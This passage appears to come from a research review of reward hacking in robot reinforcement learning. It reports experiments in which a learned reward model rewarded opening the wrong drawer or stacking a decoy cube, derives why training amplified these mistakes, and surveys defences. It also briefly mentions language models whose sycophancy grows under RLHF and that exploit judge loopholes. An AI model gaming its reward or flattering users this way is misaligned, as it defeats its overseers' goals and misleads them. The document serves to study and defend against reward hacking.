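All five training runs with Robometer raised both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues then added three runs with Robometer and three with the control reward. Across all eight runs of each kind, the wrong-object failure rate was 8.3 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the control. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about 0.02% of cases. Both kinds of run had the same starting policy, learning algorithm and number of attempts, so the difference must come from the reward.

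Robometer's published method, also used in the bowl experiment, penalizes the robot for every step until the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer runs, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The failures also passed it earlier, after 236 steps on average, compared with 295 for the successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore ended the penalty sooner, on average, than opening the right one.

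The researchers repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and a second starting policy, which had already practised with learned rewards. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points and the wrong-object failure rate by 3.8. In 2,560 pairs of attempts from the same starting conditions, one before training and one after, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Both rates could rise because most of the new successes and new wrong-object failures came from the many attempts that had previously achieved little.

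Whether this is reward hacking depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. Suppose a success is worth 1, a wrong-object failure is worth −h, and any other failure is worth 0. In the first experiment, training with Robometer changed the average true reward by 0.102 − 0.109h. If opening the wrong drawer only wastes time, the average reward rose. If h is above 0.94, it fell, even though the success rate rose.

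### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a real robot arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. They did no further training on the robot. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and each row for a trained policy combines results from three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
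| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap of 14.2 points in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear even though its size is uncertain. The rise in success with Robometer, from 10.8% to 17.5%, could be due to chance. The real trials confirm that the arm learned to open the wrong drawer, but give only weak evidence that it also got better at the task.

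### How a good average hides the mistake

AUROC, a common measure of a reward model's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the 512 attempts by the first starting policy. It fell to 0.539, close to random guessing, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

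The overall figure is a weighted average. Write S for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures and F for all failures. Then

A(S, F) = λ A(S, W) + (1 − λ) A(S, N),

where A is the AUROC between two groups and λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, so λ was 0.17. Robometer separated successes from other failures well, with an AUROC of 0.914. The formula gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85.

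Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.76. In the experiment with the second starting policy, it ranked successes against wrong-object failures worse than guessing would, with an AUROC of 0.372 over about 21,000 attempts from before, during and after training. The overall AUROC for those attempts was 0.813. Of the 16 attempts with the highest scores, 13 were wrong-object failures.

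To test whether Robometer used the drawer's name, the researchers rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer. Robometer could distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it did not use the instruction to identify the right drawer. RoboReward made the same error.

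Many of the mismatched videos and instructions in Robometer's training data probably differ in the whole scene or the type of action, so a network can reject them without checking which object the instruction names. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot does the same thing to another object in the same scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes making such examples by replacing the object the gripper is approaching with a visibly different one.

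The problem also occurs outside drawer tasks. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot that should put an onion in a pot puts an egg on the pot. The correct score is 1 out of 5, but several reward models gave the attempt a 4 or 5.

### Which outcomes become more common

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's behaviour away from that of the starting policy:

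E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀(τ) is the probability of attempt τ under the starting policy, π(τ) is its probability under the new policy, and r(τ) is its reward. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's attempts. A large β heavily penalises changes to the policy, so optimisation is weak.

To find the best policy, let Z be the average of exp(r(τ)/β) over the starting policy's attempts, and define

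π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z.

Solving this for the reward gives r(τ) = β log(π_β(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Substituting it into the objective leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π_β, so π_β is the best policy. It multiplies the probability of every attempt by exp(r(τ)/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

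The probability of an outcome, such as a wrong-object failure, is the sum over all attempts with that outcome. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the new probability of outcome c is approximately

p₀(c) × [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all attempts)/β].

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the mean for all attempts, even if it scores lower than success.

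For the first starting policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for other failures. With β = 2, the formula multiplies the success rate by 1 + (0.64 − 0.32)/2 = 1.16 and the rate of wrong-object failures by 1 + (0.61 − 0.32)/2 = 1.145. This raises successes from 17% to 20% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 16%, while other failures fall from 69% to 64%.

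*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same rule for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. It also shows that the size of the change depends on how often the starting model already does this. If the starting model never does, the formula predicts no increase.

Robots often act on the wrong object before any reinforcement learning. *InstructMove* (2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, in scenes with several similar objects and found that in most failed attempts, the robot lifted the wrong object. For example, when told to pick up a yellow lemon, the robot reached for a yellow bottle of lotion.

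The formula only approximates the main experiments, because PPO can create movements that the starting policy never made. To test it, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts by exp(r/β), choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases, averaged over the eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The predicted size was less accurate for another reward, a classifier trained on the simulator's success labels, where success rose 16 points instead of the predicted 33.

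### When success starts to fall

As β shrinks, small differences between high scores matter more. With the second starting policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.70 for wrong-object failures, 0.63 for successes and about 0.13 for other failures. The table shows what the exact formula would predict if every attempt received the mean score for its outcome.

| | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
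|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| β = 1 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| β = 0.1 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| β = 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both become more common because they replace other failures. Once few other failures remain, whichever of the two scores higher replaces the other. After training with Robometer, the measured rates were 31% for successes and 20% for wrong-object failures, close to the row for β = 1. A rising success rate at that stage does not mean that further training is safe.

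Real scores vary among attempts with the same outcome, so under strong optimisation the highest scores matter more than the means. Luo and colleagues observed the fall in success with a simpler learner. Like DSRL, it left the policy unchanged and only chose its random numbers, in this case from 24 fixed sequences. In two runs with Robometer and GRPO, successes out of 64 attempts fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53, while Robometer's average score more than doubled.

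The simpler learner also allowed a broader test of the formula, because its training is much closer to the idealised problem. Over 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. Wrong-object failures rose clearly in only 11 of the 20 training runs, and in none of the six drawer runs that used LIV, the older model that compares images with text.

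### Three predictions for stacking

The stacking experiments tested the rule before training. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the researchers swapped the two cubes, it usually stacked the other one. Learning to prefer the decoy's position would therefore make the policy stack the decoy more often and the target less often. The relevant comparison is between the scores of decoy stacks and target stacks, not between those of wrong-object failures and all attempts.

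When the arm could stack either the target cube or a near-red decoy, Robometer scored the stack higher if the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. Robometer should therefore reinforce stacking the decoy only when the decoy is in that position.

| Layout | Score, target stacked | Score, decoy stacked | Prediction | Decoy stacked, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | more mistakes | 20% → 69% |
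| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.67 | 0.45 | no increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first layout, training on the simulator's success signal eliminated the wrong stacks, so the reward had again caused the mistakes. In the other two layouts, training with Robometer raised success above 80%.

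The third layout shows that mistakes on one object can depend on what else is in the training data. Robometer scored decoy stacks from the second position 0.67 when the decoy was near-red, but 0.17 when it was blue. The policy's position preference was largely the same in both cases, so the low scores for blue cubes also trained it to avoid near-red ones.

The choice of comparison also matters. In the second layout, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, well above the mean of 0.34 for all attempts. The drawer rule would therefore have predicted more wrong stacks, but they disappeared. Anyone using the rule has to work out which behaviours replace one another, which may be harder in a kitchen than with two cubes.

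### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine cases where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. But the cases cover only two tasks, and several share a starting policy, so they are not independent. Most also rest on only three training runs with the reward in question.

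Labels are harder to get outside a simulator, because a person has to watch the videos. Luo and colleagues consider this feasible for a single round of test attempts, but not for every training attempt. In the 120 real trials of the first starting policy, Robometer averaged 0.59 on wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too. Nobody has tested that prediction by training with Robometer on the real arm.

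Rejecting a reward also gives little indication of how many mistakes to expect. With Robometer, the gap between wrong-object failures and the overall mean was 0.29 for the first starting policy and 0.36 for the second, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points with the first and only 3.8 with the second.

Research on language models offers similar evidence. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw in an automated judge a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model produced each flawed answer by how often the judge accepted it. In *SimHack*, however, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the initial rate of hacking does not by itself determine when hacking takes over, because the order of the training tasks, the learning rate and other settings also matter.

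### Putting the other objects back

If a reward fails the check, gentler training isn't enough. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had already risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training, and they kept rising at every later measurement. Subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer" didn't help either, because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes even more often than the original score did.

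Removing the evidence of progress on the wrong object worked. After each attempt, the software restores the simulator's state at each of the eight video frames, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the arm has opened the upper drawer, that drawer appears in its original position, so the attempt no longer looks like a success. The middle drawer, which the instruction names, stays where the arm left it.

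This re-rendered reward lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking layout where Robometer had reinforced the mistake, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks fell from 20% to zero. On the real arm, policies trained with the re-rendered reward succeeded about as often as those trained with the original Robometer reward, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%.

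Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, and software that can identify the objects named in the instruction. The real arm benefited only because its policy had been trained in such a simulator. The reset can also hide damage. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the glass stands upright again in the images that Robometer scores.

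## Which defences against a wrong reward have been shown to work?

Putting the other drawers back worked because Luo and colleagues already knew which mistake to remove. A general defence has to help when nobody knows what is wrong with the reward, so it needs information from a source other than the reward, such as a policy that people already trust or a person watching the robot. The defence can fail if that information is also wrong.

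### The written reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works on the maps she has in mind, which contain only dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, for which the reward has no sensible value, and drives through it.

Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w the weights of a possible true reward. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the training map, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. The method assumes that a designer who wants w writes w̃ with a probability proportional to

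exp(β w·φ̃),

where a larger β stands for a more skilful designer. Because the training map has no lava, the weight on lava does not affect behaviour there. A reward that punishes lava therefore explains the designer's choice as well as one that ignores it.

Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes nine. If the reward ignores lava, the direct route returns 5 and the detour returns 1. Suppose instead that the true reward for the lava cell is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The direct route still returns 5 on average, so a robot that plans for the average drives through the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the direct route could return −5. The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar cell even if its true reward were high.

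The tests used grid maps with 5% lava. The method reliably avoided the lava when the robot had a separate reading for each type of terrain. It also coped with two sensors that agreed on the training map but disagreed about lava, which one read as the target and the other as grass. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numbers per cell and had no reading for lava. The method still avoided lava if the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, but it did worse if a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward was based on those labels. Such a reward is not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so the method had to find a weighted sum that led to the same behaviour and estimate how uncertain that sum was. A reward model that scores camera images would probably cause the same difficulty, because it isn't a weighted sum of pixel values either.

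The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates, and needs to solve a planning problem many times. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the central assumption that the written reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment. Human designers don't always write such a reward. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 17% of the submitted rewards made a wrong policy optimal, even in the easy layouts.

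### Staying near a trusted policy

Another defence keeps the proxy reward but limits how far training can move from a base policy that people trust. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the new and base policies divide their time among states and actions. It equals the new policy's visit rate for each state-action pair divided by the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

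Suppose human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on a highway ramp, and r is 0.8. If a new policy spends 2% of its time there and otherwise drives like the humans, χ² is 0.01. A proxy gain of more than 0.06 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain. If the policy spends half its time on the ramp, χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain has to exceed 3 standard deviations for the same guarantee. The theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that enters states the base policy never visits.

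In training, the learner maximises its proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ sets the penalty's strength. A second network estimates the visit ratios by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

The usual KL penalty compares only the actions that the learned policy and the base policy take in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes to show why this can fail. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy would each time, until the patient's blood glucose is far outside the healthy range. The penalty on actions stays small, but a penalty on visited states grows because the base policy rarely let glucose reach such levels. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee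 an improvement in the true reward.

They tested both penalties in this simulator, in the traffic simulator with the highway ramp, and in a simulated epidemic where the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. The table shows the true reward, with the traffic and glucose values in thousands. Higher (less negative) is better.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
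| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented hacking in all three simulators. In traffic and glucose control, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the epidemic it achieved only 11%. These results are for the best value of λ, which the researchers chose using the true reward, so a designer who has only the proxy could not choose λ this way.

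Pessimistic offline learning also keeps a policy near familiar behaviour, but Laidlaw and colleagues left open whether it could replace their penalty.

### Planning for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the learner maximises

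r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

A smaller r allows for worse rewards and should make the policy more cautious.

This greatly improved the worst-case return, but results on the true reward were mixed. In traffic, the reference policy scored −1,004, Laidlaw's method −666 and the robust method −750. In the epidemic, the reference policy scored −12.01, Laidlaw's method −12.84 and the robust method −11.01. Laidlaw's method therefore did worse in the epidemic than the policy it was supposed to stay near, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition.

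The robust policy's performance depends heavily on r. Liu and colleagues trained with nine values of r in each of four simulated tasks, and the robust policy earned less true reward than the reference policy in 23 of the 36 cases. They selected r by the worst-case return, which a designer can calculate without the true reward, and the policies trained with the selected values outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

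In theory, setting r too low should produce an overly conservative policy, not one that is worse than the reference policy. The poor results at r = 0.1 therefore probably come from errors in estimating how often each policy visits each state. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had not trained the network for these estimates enough, so the learner still entered states the reference policy never visited. More training made the network more accurate but did not improve true reward in every task.

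### Does staying close prevent improvement?

A penalty for leaving the trusted policy also penalises improvements. Suppose the trusted policy has a proxy return of 5, the best improved policy has 8 and a hacking policy has 20, and the penalty is λ times the distance from the trusted policy. If the improved policy is at distance 1 and the hacking policy at distance 2, the improved policy scores higher than the trusted one only if λ is below 3, and higher than the hacking one only if λ is above 12, so no value of λ makes it score highest. If the hacking policy were at distance 6, any λ between 2.4 and 3 would work.

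Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for a workable λ in four grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. They found none in a world with rocks and diamonds. In a world where a supervisor is sometimes absent, they found one in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they measured distance and turned value estimates into policies. In the other two worlds, the share ranged from 0% to 60%.

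Laidlaw's results partly answer this, since most of the possible improvement remained achievable in two of the three simulators. The reference policy also matters. Both teams used a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but can earn a false reward by making them all appear watered. With the χ² penalty, Laidlaw's robot scored 9.17, compared with 5.86 for its base policy and 8.54 after training on the true reward. Opryshko's team used a different reference policy and found a workable λ there in at most 30% of runs. Staying close to the trusted policy therefore sacrifices little performance when good behaviour resembles what that policy already does, but a lot when it doesn't.

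### Screening the learner's experience

Opryshko and colleagues propose a defence that needs no trusted policy. It screens each new experience before the learner can use it:

1. If a reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the software makes two copies of the learner.
2. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates.
3. It runs both policies and scores them with the current reward model and value estimates.
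4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

In one grid world, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5. A copy of the agent that learns from this reward keeps returning to the cell and pushes the box down. The current reward model has not yet been trained on the false reward, so it gives the copy a low score, and the software discards the experience the copy learned from. Comparing policies after a single update did not work reliably, because one update barely changes behaviour.

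The reward model must first learn from data without hacks. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in versions without the loophole. They also tested three simulated robots: an arm with a hidden button worth 50 points, a four-legged robot whose faulty sensor added a false bonus for hard impacts at speed, and a running robot with a similar sensor fault. The early data for these robots could come from random movements, which rarely triggered the bonuses.

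The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks. But freezing the reward model after the early data was enough to achieve this in five of them, so clean data may account for much of the benefit. Screening helped where the early reward model contained errors.

If the scores are accurate to within ε, the method rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. This guarantee can be weak. With γ = 0.99, a reward-model error of 0.01 per step, a value error of 0.5 and test runs of 100 steps, 2ε is about 1.6, which exceeds the full value of a task worth 1. Opryshko and colleagues expect the comparison to be more accurate than this in practice, because both copies share most of the errors.

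Screening made training on the simulated robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. In nearly all the tests, the software ran both copies in the true simulator. To evaluate a suspect behaviour, a physical robot would need an accurate model of its surroundings or would have to carry out the behaviour.

The method can't reject a mistake that the reward model already scores highly. The researchers give the example of a boat-racing game in which the agent collects boosts instead of following the track. The drawer-opening arm would have had the same problem, because its early data would have contained wrong-drawer attempts that Robometer scored highly.

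### Distrusting uncertain rewards

One defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and either average their scores or lower the reward when their scores differ. If the models give the same attempt very different scores, most of them must be wrong. An ensemble works if its models make different mistakes.

Suppose each model overrates attempts at the wrong drawer by 0.3, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging five models cuts the standard deviation of the random error to 0.09 but leaves the shared error of 0.3 unchanged. The models' disagreement reflects only the random errors, so it can't be used to detect the shared one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models, showing that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that is best under the average reward,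 including any bias the models share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same problem with language models. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when their members had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But some hacks remained because every member made similar errors. In Liu's language-model test, an ensemble raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, while the robust method reached 16.32. The drawer experiment gives little reason to expect better results for robots, because RoboReward and Robometer both rewarded opening the wrong drawer, and averaging them would probably have kept the mistake.

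Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement among value estimates with disagreement among the people who supply the rewards. The agent picks the action with the highest

Q/(1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where Q is the average value estimate, σₘ the spread among five estimates and σₕ the spread among three annotators. With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σₘ + σₕ. Suppose a trap has an estimated value of 40, with σₘ = 2 and σₕ = 6, and the real goal has a value of 10, with σₘ = 0.5 and σₕ = 0. Their scores are 4.4 and 6.7, so the agent goes to the goal. If everyone agreed about the trap as closely as about the goal, the trap would score 26.7 and the agent would choose it.

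In a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, the method cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 94%, from about 4,290 to 274. However, the annotators were simulated, and Singha designed them to disagree at the traps: one gave stable scores, one found the traps moderately attractive, and one scored them erratically. In a separate comparison, the average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, so the agent hacked less but still did badly. With a simulated two-legged walker, the method kept the return near 110, while other methods reached about 350. Singha interprets 110 as stable walking and the higher returns as signs of exploitation, but the returns alone don't show how the walker moved.

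The formula also fails when values are negative. An action worth −10 scores −6.7 with a denominator of 1.5 and −1.1 with a denominator of 9, so greater uncertainty raises its score. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score applies only to positive values, yet many robot and driving rewards subtract points at every step.

### Limits on particular outcomes

A constraint limits how often a bad outcome may occur instead of assigning it a fixed penalty. In the difficult NAVSIM scenes, training with constraints improved driving, whereas training on the benchmark score had made it worse. The cars still collided more often than the constraint allowed.

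Osei shows what a constraint can guarantee when the designer knows every loophole. In the grid world where a robot can hide dirt under a rug, each patch of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has reached the bin, lies under a rug, or is still in the robot at the end. If the cost counts the last two outcomes, then over an episode

gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost.

If the software ended the episode before the cost could exceed K, the true reward could never be more than K below the proxy gain. Osei did not train this version, but instead subtracted 2 points from the reward for each unit of cost, so the limit was a penalty inside the reward. The robot stopped hiding dirt and delivered two of the four patches, compared with none before.

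The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because the penalised robot also learned from 20 honest demonstrations, which supplied half of every training batch, and practised for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the original robot.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints shift the problem from specifying a reward to specifying the constraints. For example, a limit on how much dirt a cleaning robot can hide would not stop it from breaking a vase.

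### People who keep labelling

A person watching the robot can often recognise a mistake that nobody anticipated. If people label outcomes throughout training, their labels also cover new behaviour that a learned reward may misjudge.

The best evidence comes from physical robots. Amin and colleagues' shirt-folding robot reached a 97% success rate with labels from people. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm that did better with a person's judgements than with RoboReward, though the difference could be due to chance.

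Labelling takes a long time on a real robot because someone usually has to reset the scene as well. If an attempt and its reset together took 90 seconds, the 1,200 attempts in the shirt-folding experiment would occupy a person for 30 hours. The 5,040 attempts in one of the simulated drawer runs would take 126 hours. Labelling every attempt is therefore more practical for methods that learn from a few hundred attempts.

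Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every attempt. If a robot acts on the wrong object in 10% of its attempts, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. For a mistake that happens once in 1,000 attempts, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. Sampling during training can also catch mistakes that a single check before training misses, because the robot may not have learned them yet.

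People can label only what they can see, so they would still have approved of the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp the ball.

Of these general defences, only human labelling has direct evidence from training on a physical robot. The re-rendered reward also reduced mistakes on a real arm, but its training took place in a simulator, and it targets one known kind of error.

| Defence | Assumption | Strongest test | Known failure |
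|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The written reward works well in the training environment | Toy world: unforeseen lava on a grid | Less reliable when the reward is based on a classifier's labels |
| Penalty on visited states | Proxy and true reward correlate under a trusted policy | Simulation: traffic, epidemic and glucose control | Little improvement when good behaviour is far from the trusted policy |
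| Training for the worst reward | The assumed correlation is about right | Simulation: the same three systems | Less true reward than the reference policy in 23 of 36 cases |
| Screening experience | The early data contain no hacks | Simulation: three robots with false bonuses | The reward model already values the mistake |
| Ensembles and uncertainty discounting | Models or people disagree where the reward is wrong | Toy world: traps on a grid; also language models | All the models share an error |
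| Constraints | The designer can name and measure the bad outcomes | Simulation: difficult driving scenes | Outcomes that nobody listed |
| Continued human labelling | People can see whether an attempt succeeded | Hardware: folding shirts | The camera angle hides the failure |
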